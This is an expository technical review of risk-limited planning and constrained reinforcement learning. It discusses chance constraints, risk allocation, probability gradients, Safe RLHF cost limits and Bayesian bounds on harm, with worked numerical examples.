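In one test, a vehicle crossed a 100-by-100 grid in 50 steps, with five rectangular obstacles and random disturbances. Ono, Pavone and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs for each risk limit.

| Limit (Δ) | Measured failure rate | Expected violations per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.05% | 8.70 |
| 1% | 0.81% | 0.95 |
| 0.1% | 0.06% | 0.09 |

The expected violations are below the limit mainly because no penalty produces exactly Δ. The failure rates are lower still because some runs contain more than one violation. The last failure rate is based on only about six failed runs, and a true rate slightly above 0.1% could also have produced that many. The assurance that the limit holds comes from the proof, which depends on the model's probabilities being right.

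The Mars test used real terrain, a square two kilometres wide with four million possible landing points. The lander could shift its landing point by up to 3 km during entry, then 20 m and finally 6 m, with a random error each time. The planner tried to minimise the distance the rover had to drive to its scientific targets.

| Limit (Δ) | Price of a failure (λ) | Risk of the plan | Expected drive |
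|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 725 m | 0.990% | 637.81 m |
| 0.1% | 801 m | 0.016% | 644.82 m |
| 0.01% | 910 m | 0.0094% | 645.54 m |

Making the limit 100 times stricter lengthened the expected drive by less than eight metres. The rates at which risk trades against distance are the penalties a designer would otherwise have had to guess. At 725 m, one more percentage point of risk is worth about seven metres.

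With a limit of 0.1%, the plan had a risk of only 0.016%, about a sixth of what was permitted. When the penalty per failure was below about 800 m, the best place to aim for was near a target labelled D, and the risk was above 0.1%. With a higher penalty, the best place was near target E, where the drive was longer but there were fewer obstacles, and the risk dropped to 0.016%. No penalty produced a risk between these two levels. The loss was small, since 0.084 percentage points of unused risk multiplied by 801 m per failure is 67 cm.

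With randomly placed targets and a 0.1% limit, the search averaged about 16 rounds and three minutes on a desktop computer. It produces a table with an action for every state, so even a spacecraft with a slow processor can follow it.

### Counting a failure only once

How much Boole's inequality overstates the risk depends on how violations overlap. Ono, Williams and Blackmore show that the sum of the violations' probabilities equals the true risk if no two violations can happen in the same run, and is N times the true risk if N violations always happen together. If violations are independent and their probabilities add up to a limit of 1%, the true risk is above 0.99%. But a vehicle that gets stuck inside an obstacle for five steps counts as five violations, so a 1% chance of getting stuck would use up a 5% limit.

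The planner can avoid this by treating failure as the end of the run. Shi, Karapetyan and colleagues (2022) do this in *Risk-aware UAV-UGV Rendezvous with Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Process*, where a drone has to meet a ground vehicle to recharge. If the battery runs out, the model moves to a failure state, adds 1 to the failure count and stops. Since the count can only be 0 or 1, its average is exactly the probability of failure.

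They then solve the problem as a linear program. Its unknowns are the expected number of times the drone takes each action in each state. Total travel time and the probability of failure are both weighted sums of these unknowns, so the computer can minimise travel time while limiting the probability of failure, without a separate search for λ. With about 54,000 states, preparing the program took 15 minutes and solving it took one second. In simulation, limits of 1%, 20% and 50% gave failure rates of 0.975%, 20.1% and 49.7%.

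If a run ends at failure, an agent that minimises cost can lower its total by failing, as *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) points out. Shi and colleagues' results seem to contain an example. Successful flights took 10,418 seconds on average with the 20% limit and 10,404 seconds with the 50% limit. The policy accepted 30 percentage points more risk even though successful flights became only 14 seconds shorter, probably because a drone with an empty battery adds no more travel time in the model. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* proposes optimising the cost of safe runs only. A designer can also add a penalty to each failed run for the work it left undone.

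### The same agent with a penalty and with a threshold

Suppose a delivery robot can take three routes. In dry weather, route A gives a reward of 100 and fails 5% of the time, B gives 90 and fails 1%, and C gives 60 and fails 0.1%. If the risk threshold Δ is 2%, the best single route is B. The robot can do slightly better by choosing at random, taking A on a quarter of its trips and B on the rest. Its risk is then exactly 2% and its average reward is 92.5.

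This mixture implies a penalty of 250 per failure, because moving from B to A gains 10 and adds four percentage points of risk (10 / 0.04 = 250). Subtracting the expected penalty leaves A and B each worth 87.5. In dry weather, a designer might therefore think that a penalty of 250 is much the same as a threshold of 2%.

Rain raises the risk of A to 10% and of B to 4%, and leaves C as it was.

| Route | Reward | Risk when dry | Risk in rain | Reward minus penalty when dry | Reward minus penalty in rain |
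|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 5% | 10% | 87.5 | 75 |
| B | 90 | 1% | 4% | 87.5 | 80 |
| C | 60 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 59.75 | 59.75 |

With the penalty, the robot now takes B, at twice the risk the designer intended. With the threshold, it must either take C, for a reward of 60, or mix B and C. The best mixture uses B on about 49% of trips and earns 74.6. The penalty per failure that the threshold implies has risen from 250 to about 769.

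A threshold fixes the risk, but the robot then gives up more reward to avoid a failure in some circumstances than in others. A penalty fixes that trade-off and lets the risk vary. The choice depends on which of the two the designer knows. If a failure is as bad as losing 250, the robot with the threshold gives up 15.4 in the rain to avoid an expected loss of 5. If nobody can say how bad a failure is, but a regulator has set the limit at 2%, the robot with the penalty exceeds that limit whenever it rains.

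Ono, Williams and Blackmore measured how much the probability of failure varies under a fixed penalty. They placed an obstacle at random on each of 100 maps and had a planner find a path across. With a penalty of 10 for each step inside the obstacle, the probability of failure ranged from 9.6% to 100%, depending on where the obstacle was. With a penalty of 100, the range was 0.9% to 12.15%, and with a penalty of 1, the path went straight through the obstacle every time. On a similar set of maps, their own planner, given a 1% limit on the probability of failure, failed 0.96% of the time on average, with little variation between maps.

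### Choosing at random

In the route example, randomising gains 2.5 in dry weather and 14.6 in the rain. Each gain equals the penalty for failure times the risk that the best single route leaves unused (250 × 1% and 769 × 1.9%). In larger problems, the same product is an upper bound on the gain. In the Mars test with a 0.1% limit, choosing randomly between targets D and E could have shortened the expected drive by at most 67 cm under the same limit on expected violations. Randomising is therefore most useful when an agent has only a few, very different options.

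*Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (2026) reports a larger gain in a simulated navigation experiment. The agent could cross a picking zone, where it might make contact with something, or take a longer route around it. At limits of 20% and 10%, an algorithm that kept adjusting the penalty for contact achieved an average cost of 25.49, against 29.35 for the best single policy within the limit. But the limit held only on average over time, and individual instances could exceed it.

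Policies that may randomise are also easier to compute, and efficient algorithms exist for them. Khonji (2023) notes in *A Fully Polynomial Time Approximation Scheme for Constrained MDPs* that finding the best non-random policy is NP-hard even when the agent plans only two steps ahead, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. Khonji's algorithm finds a non-random policy as close to the best as the designer likes in reasonable time, but only for problems in which each state shares possible futures with a few others.

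Some designers still reject randomising. In the dry-weather example, the 2% limit holds only until the robot makes its random choice. If it picks route A, the customer faces a 5% risk. After an accident, the operator would have to explain that the robot took the more dangerous route because of a random number. The choices can also look odd. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, a drone with 20% of its battery left goes to recharge with probability 0.997 and flies on with probability 0.003, because this mix uses up the last of a 1% risk limit.

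For a task that recurs, the robot can take A on every fourth trip instead, which gives the same average risk and a schedule that anyone can inspect. A spacecraft lands only once, so its designer has to choose between a randomized plan and one that leaves some of the allowed risk unused. The designer can first calculate how much performance would be lost by leaving that risk unused. I'd give up 67 cm of driving for a plan that engineers can check line by line, but a loss of 14.6 out of 74.6 is harder to dismiss.

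### Sharing the risk out over time

Dynamic programming needs a list of states, which is awkward for an aircraft whose position is continuous. The p-Sulu planner of Ono, Williams and Blackmore works directly with continuous positions. It splits the limit Δ into shares that add up to no more than Δ, one for each constraint at each time step. If the probability of violating each constraint stays within its share, the whole plan meets the limit by Boole's inequality.

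Each share determines a safety margin. If disturbances follow a normal distribution, a share of 1% requires the planned path to stay 2.3 standard deviations away from the obstacle, and a share of 0.1% requires 3.1. The simplest approach gives every step an equal share, but this wastes most of the permitted risk, because a vehicle far from any obstacle gains nothing from a narrower margin. Ono, Williams and Blackmore compare the problem to driving a racing car, where a good driver goes close to the wall at a corner to save time and stays well away from it on the straight.

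They tested the difference on 100 maps with a limit of 1%. With equal shares, the average failure rate was 0.022% and the cost was 0.726. When the planner chose the shares itself, the failure rate was 0.96% and the cost was 0.666, about 8% lower. Planning took an average of 55 seconds per map, compared with 0.4 seconds for equal shares. A third method, which planned against 100 random samples of the disturbances, had the lowest cost but failed 12.4% of the time. A plan that avoids failure in nearly all of 100 samples can still fail often in new ones.

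In simulated air-taxi flights over Massachusetts, a planner that ignored uncertainty entered a no-fly zone in 23% to 37% of runs. With a risk limit of 0.01%, p-Sulu reduced this to less than 0.003%, and the cost rose by only 11% to 14%. However, these figures cover the aircraft's position only once a minute, and at top speed it could travel 15 km between checks, so a path can cut the corner of a no-fly zone without the planner counting it. Ono, Williams and Blackmore note that tightening the constraints is a known remedy.

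*Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) uses the same idea in a controller that allocates risk while it runs. *Risk-Bounded Multi-Agent Visual Navigation via Iterative Risk Allocation* (2025) applies it to several agents, dividing one limit among them. When an agent can't find a path within its share, the planner gives it part of the others' shares, so it can pass through a narrow gap while they keep to safer paths.

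### Spending leftover risk after replanning

A complete policy from dynamic programming already covers every situation, so the agent never has to replan. Many agents instead plan part of the way, act, and plan again, and their designers have to decide how much risk each new plan may take. If the agent has just survived a step with risk p, the limit for the rest of the run is

Δ′ = (Δ − p) / (1 − p)

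In the three-state example of Brázdil and colleagues, surviving the first play lowers the limit from 0.6 to 0.2. But the agent can still use any part of the limit it has not used. If a robot has a 2% risk limit for the day and takes a 1% risk in the morning, it can take a risk of about 1% in the afternoon.

The calculation is harder when the agent learns something along the way. Suppose that half of all mornings are icy, that the robot could avoid all risk in either kind of weather, and that its limit is 2%. On a dry morning, it might reason that it would have taken no risk on ice, and so allow itself a 4% risk. If it reasons the same way on icy mornings, its overall risk is 4%, because it has used the same allowance twice. The designer can prevent this by fixing each kind of weather's share of the allowance in advance.

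RAlph, the planner that Brázdil and colleagues built, can make this error. At each step it builds a tree of possible futures and solves a linear program over the tree to choose an action. It then updates the limit, assuming that the outcomes that didn't occur would have carried the lowest achievable risk. It also relies on learned estimates of the risk beyond the edge of the tree, so it has no formal guarantee, but it stayed within its limits in tests of 1,000 runs each. In a maze with 6.5 million states and a limit of 10%, it failed 6.2% of the time. An earlier algorithm with the same limit failed 65% of the time in a much smaller maze, because it searched too slowly to find a good plan.

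Some planners apply the full risk limit again each time they replan. In *Safe Mission-Level Path Planning for Exploration of Lunar Shadowed Regions*, Lamarre, Malhotra and Kelly (2024) simulate a solar-powered rover that visits dark craters and has to return to sunlight before its battery runs out. Random faults stop it for ten hours at a time. The first plan may have a risk of at most 2%, calculated on the assumption that the rover heads for safety after any fault. When a fault occurs, the rover instead looks for a new plan that visits more sites, again with a limit of 2%.

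This can break the original limit. Suppose serious faults account for a 2% risk, and half of all missions have a minor fault from which the rover could return with no risk. If the rover accepts another 2% risk to carry on after each minor fault, the total risk is 3%. In 10,000 simulations by Lamarre and colleagues, the actual risk was 1.5%, within the limit for that scenario. The method of Ono, Pavone and colleagues had a risk of 0.8% on the same task and visited almost as many sites, but it took two hours to compute a policy, while Lamarre and colleagues' method took half an hour to compute a first plan.

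A limit that applies afresh at every moment does have the advantage of ruling out plans that could lead to a high-risk situation. A plan can meet a 2% limit at the start even if it has a 5% chance of leading to a point where the risk of failure is 40%. An agent that reaches that point is still following an approved plan, although few operators would want it to continue if it could turn back. Lamarre and colleagues' planner rejects such plans because it applies the 2% limit at every point along the planned route. A designer can combine the two rules by having the agent record the risk it has taken and limiting each new plan's risk to the remaining allowance or a fixed ceiling, whichever is lower.

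## Training a learner to stay under the threshold

A planner that is given the probabilities of each action's outcomes can calculate a policy's risk before anyone runs it, but a learner has to run the policy many times and count the failures. To improve the policy, the learner also has to use those runs to estimate the gradient of the risk, which shows how a small change in each of the policy's parameters would raise or lower the probability of failure.

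When failures are rare, the learner gets little information for either estimate. Suppose Δ is 0.1% and the learner does 100 runs between updates. If its policy is exactly at the limit, about 90% of these batches contain no failure. If the policy has ten times the permitted risk, 37% of batches still contain none. Researchers mostly test their learners with limits between 5% and 20%, which allow plenty of failures to learn from but are far higher than most designers want for serious harms.

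### A second value function for risk

The algorithm of Geibel and Wysotzki learns two numbers for every action in every state. One is the usual estimate of future reward. The other is the probability of ending in an error state. Because an error ends the run, as in Shi and colleagues' planner, the learner can treat risk as an expected cost and estimate it the way it estimates reward. After each step it moves its estimate part of the way towards what it has just observed:

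risk(x, u) ← (1 − η) × risk(x, u) + η × [r + risk(x′, u′)]

Here x is the state, u the action, x′ the next state and u′ the action the learner would choose there. The cost r is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and η sets the size of the correction.

The learner then picks the action with the highest value of ξ × reward − risk. It starts with ξ = 0, so it looks for the policy with the lowest risk, which shows whether the limit can be met. It then raises ξ in small steps, relearning each time, until the risk exceeds Δ. The penalty for failure is 1/ξ, so this is the same as starting with a very large penalty and lowering it. Askew and Ono also searched for a penalty, but they could calculate the risk at each value, whereas this learner has to estimate it.

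In Geibel and Wysotzki's feed-tank experiment, a controller picks one of 21 outflow rates at each of 16 steps. The outflow feeds a distillation column that works best with a steady flow of 0.8, but the flow into the tank is random and falls from about 1.8 to 0.2 before recovering. A run fails if the tank level ever leaves the range from 0.25 to 0.75. Li and colleagues, who first posed the problem, solved it in 2002 by assuming normally distributed inflows. The table gives the total squared deviation from the ideal flow, so lower is better.

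| Controller | Limit of 20% | Limit of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' fixed schedule | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Learned fixed schedule | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |
| Learned controller that sees the tank level | 0.0076 | 0.0200 |

Most of the improvement comes from observing the tank during operation. When the learner, like the engineers, had to produce a fixed schedule, it did slightly better than they did at 20% risk and worse at 10%. Its main advantage is that it needs neither the equations nor a normal distribution. In a harder version, two chemical concentrations also had to stay in range, and their distribution had two peaks. The lowest risk the learner could reach was 6.2%, so it had no policy that would meet a 5% limit. Geibel and Wysotzki expected that more information, such as the inflow rates, would lower that figure.

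The tank also gives a practical example of a dangerous policy whose returns have zero variance. A controller that always releases 0.8 gets a perfect return on every run, however often the tank overflows. A learner designed to avoid bad or variable returns chose that policy at every caution setting.

If the algorithm discounts future rewards but not the risk, the best policy may have to change over time or randomise, and a learner that considers only fixed rules can switch back and forth between them. Discounting the risk as well prevents this but understates the risk. Geibel and Wysotzki suggest learning with the discounted risk and using the undiscounted risk to decide when to stop raising ξ.

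### Limits on average cost

Most later researchers limited the expected total cost instead, because the standard formula for the gradient of the reward works for costs too. Lagrangian methods adjust the multiplier λ, the weight given to cost, during training. They raise it when the measured cost is above the limit and lower it when the cost is below. Constrained policy optimization, which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, restricts each update to a small region around the current policy, where simple approximations of the reward and the cost are fairly accurate. Within that region, the algorithm looks for the update with the highest predicted reward that keeps the predicted cost within the limit.

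Both control an average, and Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, object that this spreads the danger of one moment over the whole run. A car has to keep its distance from other traffic at all times, and a good average distance doesn't prevent a collision. They train an emergency controller to maximise the agent's long-run survival rate, and a second controller to keep costs low while the agent stays safe. This objective suits an agent that runs indefinitely, because any constant risk per step makes failure certain in the end, and no limit below 100% on the probability of failure over the whole run could hold. But the method maximises the survival rate, so the designer can't set it.

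For a run of n steps, a learner can still meet a probability limit Δ by using the stricter constraint from Ono, Pavone and colleagues' planner, which keeps the expected number of violations at or below Δ. The agent may then spend at most a fraction Δ/n of the run in unsafe states, on average.

Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much reward the substitute can cost. If the policy is flexible enough to represent any behaviour, the loss is at most

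λ × Δ × (n − 1)/n

where λ is the price, at the best solution, of the share of time spent unsafe. The loss is therefore small when the limit is easy to meet. When safety is expensive, λ is high, and the learner may do noticeably better if it can work with the probability itself.

### A gradient for the probability itself

The obstacle was that nobody had an exact expression for the gradient of that probability. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022), in *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, derived one:

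∇ Pr(safe run) = E[G × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)]

G is 1 if every state in the run was safe and 0 otherwise. π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy picks action aₜ in state sₜ, and its gradient is the change in the parameters that would make that action more likely. After a safe run, the learner makes every action it took slightly more likely, and after a failed run it leaves the policy unchanged. Each action is credited with the result of the whole run, rather than only with what happens after it as in the usual formula for rewards, because one early violation makes the whole run a failure.

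The formula is exact on average but noisy. When failures are rare, almost every run gets the same credit, and the learner has to detect a small difference between batches that look alike. Subtracting a constant from G leaves the formula's average unchanged. If that constant is 1, safe runs contribute nothing and failed runs make their actions less likely. Either way, the learner can only find out how to avoid failures by comparing failed runs with safe ones.

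To reduce the noise, Chen and colleagues added a learned estimate of the probability of staying safe from the next step onwards. If the run has been safe so far, each action gets credit equal to that estimate, so the learner can use the early part of a run that later fails. They combine this with a multiplier, λ, that changes after every run. With Δ = 5% and the step size they used in a navigation task, a safe run lowers λ by 0.0001 and a failed run raises it by 0.0019. These changes cancel out when one run in 20 fails.

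One experiment with a simulated moon landing required the craft to stay below a set speed throughout the descent in at least 95% of landings. Ten policies were trained with each method, and each was tested on 200 landings.

| Training method | Landings that stayed below the speed limit |
|---|---|
| No constraint | 84.3% |
| Limit on cumulative cost | 89.0% |
| Probability gradient, credit for whole safe runs | 93.3% |
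| Probability gradient with an estimate of future safety | 95.3% |

Only the last method reached the target, and its small margin could be due to chance. The comparison tests the learning algorithms more than the two kinds of limit. Any policy that met the strict cumulative limit would have landed safely at least 95% of the time, so the learner that landed safely 89.0% of the time either failed to meet that limit or used a looser one.

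A driving task from Safety Gym, a set of standard tests, shows why the spread across training runs matters as well as the average. Without a constraint, the policies were safe 79.9% of the time on average, with a spread of 39.9 points. This is almost exactly what we would see if eight policies out of ten were nearly always safe and two nearly always failed. With a limit on cumulative cost, the average was 89.4% and the spread 29.8, which is consistent with nine policies that are nearly always safe and one that nearly always fails. The probability gradient averaged 99.1% with a spread of 2.0, and its reward was almost twice that of the cumulative limit (14.6 against 7.9). The smaller spread is probably the more useful result for a designer who will train one policy and deploy it, because a method that is safe 89% of the time on average may produce a policy that fails on nearly every run.

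The multiplier λ reacts to failures that have already happened, and the policy takes time to respond to a change in λ. By then λ may have risen too far. Undoing the effect of one failure on λ takes 19 safe runs at Δ = 5% and 999 at Δ = 0.1%, so the policy can stay too cautious for long periods, then become too risky as λ falls.

Chen and colleagues prove that their algorithm meets the limit on average over all of training, so a learner that alternated between policies with a 1% and a 9% risk would satisfy a 5% limit. Their proof would cover a policy picked at random from all those that training produced, but the last one could be on either side of the limit. The proof also assumes that the learner finds a nearly optimal policy for each value of the penalty weight λ before changing it, but in the experiments the learner made only one update between changes. In the navigation task, λ settled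 at about 20 with one version of the gradient and 10 with the other, and the share of safe runs settled near 95%. These figures are running averages, which can look steady while the underlying values still swing. An engineer choosing a policy to deploy should look at the unsmoothed values and test that policy itself.

### Staying within the limit during training

A learner that practises on a real chemical plant needs every policy it tries to be within the limit, whereas only the final policy has to be safe if training takes place in a simulator. Lagrangian methods are poorly suited to training on a real plant because the penalty weight λ usually needs time to reach the right level. Chen and colleagues' navigation learner started with λ at zero, so it ignored safety at first. Geibel and Wysotzki's learner approaches the limit from the cautious side, but it has to fail many times to learn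 what the cautious policy is.

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, address this with a method called RSGF-RL, for "robust safe gradient flow". It has no multiplier to adjust. Before each update, the learner works out the change it would make to improve the reward alone, then finds the nearest change d that satisfies

a × V + ∇V · d + (b/2) × ‖d‖² ≤ 0

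V is the current risk minus Δ, so it is negative when the policy's risk is below the limit. ∇V · d is the predicted change in risk. The last term discourages large steps, because the prediction is less reliable further from the current policy. The constants a and b are positive. The learner then moves its parameters by h × d, where h is the step size.

Suppose Δ is 5% and a × h is 0.1, ignoring the last term. A policy with a 3% risk is two percentage points below the threshold and can use at most a tenth of that margin in one update, so its risk can rise to at most 3.2%. A policy with a 9% risk is four points above the threshold and must reduce its risk by at least 0.4 points in one update. If no change satisfies the inequality, the learner ignores the reward and updates the policy to reduce the risk. In practice, proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm, generates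 the proposed change, and the rule accepts or replaces it.

With exact values for the risk and its gradient, and small enough steps, a policy that starts within the limit never leaves it. With estimates, Mestres and colleagues prove that its risk exceeds Δ by no more than a margin:

margin = z + ε + (z′ + ε)² / [2a(b − Lh)]

Here z is the bias in the estimated risk, z′ the bias in its gradient, and L a bound on how fast the gradient changes. The sampling error ε shrinks as the learner does more runs per update, but more runs don't reduce the biases. If the first policy is unsafe, its excess risk shrinks by a factor of at least 1 − ah with every update until only the margin is left. These results hold with a stated probability, which falls as the number of updates grows. A designer who knew the margin could subtract it from Δ so that the original limit holds throughout training.

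The researchers trained a Unitree G1 humanoid robot to walk, squat and crawl, with a 10% limit on the probability of a violation during a ten-second episode. While walking, the robot had to keep its base at least 0.67 m above the ground, lean no more than about 20 degrees sideways or 29 degrees forwards or backwards, and keep its centre of pressure between its feet. While squatting, its base had to stay above 0.4 m, and while crawling, its base and head had to stay below 0.2 m. They also trained a small drone, with a 5% limit, to stay at least 10 cm from the edge of its arena and from obstacles, some of which flew towards it.

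In simulation, the constrained policies broke the rules much less often than plain PPO and earned comparable rewards. In the squatting task, RSGF-RL was safer than both constrained policy optimization and a Lagrangian version of PPO. It earned more reward than the first and nearly the same as the second. A fixed penalty did about as well as RSGF-RL, but only at the right size, which differed between tasks and wasn't known beforehand. With the drone, larger penalties made PPO's training unstable. The policies then ran on the real machines without further training, and the drone avoided its obstacles and stayed inside the arena. Mestres and colleagues describe these trials as successful but give no failure rate. The trials therefore show that the policies work outside the simulator, but not that the 10% and 5% limits hold there.

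The proofs don't establish those limits either, as the researchers partly acknowledge. They list several assumptions that the experiments didn't meet:

- The learner did fewer runs per update than the theory requires.
- Its steps were larger than the theory allows.
- Nobody has a tight estimate of the biases, which come from standard shortcuts in PPO and in the learned cost estimates.
- In the crawling task, the height limit tightened from 0.3 m to 0.2 m during training, while the proof covers only a constraint that stays the same.

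The squatting policy has more than 160,000 parameters, so the theory would require tens of billions of runs before every update to keep the sampling error to 0.01, with each component of the gradient estimate no larger than 1. The learner used about half a second of experience from each of 4,096 simulated robots. With the learner's settings for a and h, the proof would guarantee only that any initial excess risk falls by about 6% over the whole of training. The low violation rates are therefore an experimental finding, and a different robot or task would need its own tests.

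The experiments also didn't constrain the probability directly. When Mestres and colleagues tried to, learning tended to stall, perhaps because a single yes or no per episode gives too little information about what went wrong. They went back to a version of the cumulative cost, which penalizes every unsafe step and adds a small incentive to keep away from the boundary. Without discounting, meeting that cost limit would guarantee the probability limit, but they discounted later costs by 1% per step because that worked better in practice. Over the 500 steps of a humanoid episode, their formula then allows a probability of failure up to about 30 times Δ. For Δ = 10%, that is more than 100%, so the formula doesn't limit the probability.

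Even a learner that stayed within its limit at every update could fail many times during training. Training the squatting policy took about 590 million steps, equivalent to 137 days of continuous practice or 1.2 million episodes. At a 10% risk per episode, that allows about 118,000 failures. These do no damage in a simulator, but anyone who trains a real machine needs to limit the risk over the whole of training as well as in each episode.

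A learner that uses its full risk allowance in simulation leaves no room for hazards that the simulator omits. If a policy fails in 5% of simulated episodes, and a real floor adds an independent 3% chance of slipping, the policy will fail in about 8% of real episodes. Training can make the error worse, because the learner will favour actions that earn reward and wrongly appear safe in the simulator. Mestres and colleagues randomised friction, disturbances and sensor errors during training, which makes a policy less dependent on any one setting but can't account for a hazard that nobody included.

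### Training language models under a cost limit

Developers use the same approach to make language models less harmful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to write answers that score well. If people judge helpfulness and harmlessness together, the developer can't tell how much the model traded one for the other. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) therefore collects separate judgements and uses those on helpfulness to train a reward model and those on harm to train a cost model. The cost model gives harmful answers a positive cost and safe answers a negative one. The language model then maximises the average reward while a Lagrangian multiplier keeps the average cost below a limit.

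A limit on average cost doesn't directly limit the probability of harm. Suppose the average cost must be at most 0, and a model gives harmful answers with a cost of 2 in 20% of cases and safe answers with a cost of −1 in the rest. Its average cost is −0.4, so it passes. A model that gives a catastrophic answer with a cost of 50 in 1% of cases and the same safe answers in the rest has a slightly better average of −0.49. If costs were never negative, a limit on the average would also place a weak limit on the probability of high costs, but here very safe answers can cancel out harmful ones.

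A developer could limit the probability of harm, as far as the cost model can recognise it, by giving every harmful answer a cost of 1 and every other answer a cost of 0. But training would not reward the language model for making a harmful answer less harmful, and once harmful answers became rare, the model would have little to learn from, which is also why the humanoid's training stalled. One compromise is to train on the graded cost and use the 0-or-1 cost to decide whether the trained model is acceptable.

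The average also runs over prompts. If 2% of requests are dangerous and the model gives a harmful answer to half of them, only 1% of all its answers are harmful, yet anyone who asks for dangerous help gets it half the time. To address this, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) apply the constraint to each prompt separately. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) keep the limit on average cost but train against a pessimistic version of it, then test the finished model before accepting it. Their test accounts only for uncertainty about the average, so a model can pass it and still give harmful answers to most requests of one rare kind.

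Replacing the average with CVaR would put more weight on the worst cases, but also magnify mistakes in the human judgements. At the 5% level, an error about the worst runs can count up to 20 times as much as in an average. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Ni and Lai (2026) study what happens when someone deliberately reverses some of the comparisons. Their method gives less weight to comparisons of a kind the learner knows little about, because a false answer there would distort the estimated reward most. The same concern applies to a cost model, since it has the fewest human judgements on the rare answers that matter most for a strict limit.

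## Estimating the risk when the agent's model of the world may be wrong

A planner or run-time filter can only compare the threshold Δ with an estimate of the risk. Some estimates will be too low, and an agent that searches for high reward tends to find actions whose risk is underestimated, because dangerous shortcuts often bring high reward. One remedy is to consider several theories of how the world works and judge each action by the most pessimistic one that is still plausible. Researchers have proved that this bounds the true risk under certain conditions, but the experiment accompanying the proofs uses a toy problem.

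### How a search for reward finds the estimator's mistakes

Suppose a delivery robot has 1,000 possible routes and a limit of Δ = 1% on the risk of a crash. On 900 of them, the true risk is 0.5%. The other 100 are shortcuts that earn more reward but have a true risk of 10%. The risk estimator gives the correct risk for all 900 safe routes and 95 of the shortcuts, but it estimates the other five at 0.5%. If the robot chose at random among the 905 routes with an estimated risk below the limit, its average risk would be 0.55%. But it chooses the one with the highest reward, which is one of the five misjudged shortcuts, so its true risk is 10%, ten times the limit.

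The problem grows with the number of options. If the estimator has an independent 5% chance of missing each shortcut, the chance that it misses at least one is 40% with 10 shortcuts and over 99% with 100. A planner that finds more shortcuts therefore needs a more accurate estimator.

An agent can exceed its risk limit even when its estimates are unbiased, because it is more likely to accept actions whose risk it has underestimated. Suppose every route has a true risk of 2%, and the estimates are 1%, 2% or 3% with equal probability. The estimates average 2%, but a robot with a 1% limit takes only the routes estimated at 1%, so every route it takes has twice the permitted risk. Calibrating the cutoff on labelled examples helps only if those examples resemble the actions the agent will choose.

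### Shields that rely on a known model

A probabilistic shield is a filter that blocks an agent's riskiest actions, even while it is still learning. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues build one for MDPs in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018). They use formal verification to calculate the probabilities for critical decisions in the part of the MDP that matters for safety. A learning algorithm then pursues reward using the actions the shield allows. In tests on the arcade game PAC-MAN and on service robots, the learner needed orders of magnitude fewer episodes with the shield.

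The learner doesn't have to know the whole MDP in advance, but the shield needs correct probabilities for the dangerous part. If the model gives a ghost in PAC-MAN a 1% chance of turning left and the true figure is 20%, verification will produce a precise but wrong estimate of the risk.

A designer without such a model can learn one from recorded runs. *ProbGuard* (2025) does this for a monitor that predicts whether an agent will stay safe. In its driving-simulator tests, it learned each model from 30 runs of a scenario. A hazard that occurs in 1% of runs would be missing from 74% of samples of that size.

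### Several theories instead of one model

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, derive limits on the risk without assuming that anyone knows the true model. They start from a list of theories, each of which gives probabilities for what the agent will observe and for the harm an action will cause. Every theory has a prior, which is its weight before any data. Its posterior, or weight after the data, follows from Bayes' rule:

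P(theory | data) ∝ P(theory) × P(data | theory)

Suppose one of several theories of the world is right, but the agent doesn't know which. Averaging their forecasts can understate the danger if the correct theory predicts more danger than most of the others. The highest forecast can't be too low, but it may come from an absurd theory, so the risk estimate also has to depend on how plausible each theory is.

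For example, suppose a robot with a 2% risk limit is deciding whether to cross a frozen pond.

| Theory | Posterior | Risk of falling through | Posterior × risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ice is thick | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| The ice is thin in places | 9% | 5% | 0.45% |
| The ice is weak everywhere | 1% | 60% | 0.60% |

The average forecast is the sum of the last column, 1.14%, so a robot that used it would cross. That would be reasonable if the robot crossed many ponds and the ice varied between them in these proportions. But if each theory describes all the ice in the region and the third is true, the risk is 60% at every pond.

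### The bound for independent data

The mathematics is simplest when the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. If the true theory has a prior above zero and no two theories make identical predictions, its posterior approaches 1 as data accumulate. Bengio and colleagues' rule picks the theory with the largest product of posterior and risk, then uses that theory's risk as the estimate. Once there are enough data,

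Pr(harm | true theory) ≤ Pr(harm | cautious theory)

This holds because the cautious theory's product is, by definition, at least as large as the true theory's. Once the true theory has the highest posterior, the cautious theory's posterior is no higher, so its risk must be at least as high. In the pond example, the rule selects the theory that the ice is weak everywhere, so the estimated risk is 60% and the robot stays on the bank.

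The theorem doesn't give the amount of data needed. It also applies only once the most probable theory is the true one, and by then that theory's own forecast would be exact. The extra caution is most useful before then, when the theorem gives no guarantee.

### The bound for dependent data

An agent's choices affect what it observes next, so its data are rarely independent. The true theory's posterior probability may then never approach 1, but with probability at least 1 − δ, it never falls below δ times its prior. For example, if δ is 5% and the prior is 1%, the posterior has at least a 95% chance of never falling below 0.05%.

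Bengio and colleagues explain this by comparing 1 divided by the posterior to a share price that is never expected to rise. The probability that such a price reaches 20 times its starting value is at most 1 in 20. If it were higher, investors could profit on average by buying shares and waiting for the price to reach that level.

This floor gives a first bound on the risk:

Pr(harm | true theory) ≤ max over theories of [posterior × risk] / (δ × prior of the true theory)

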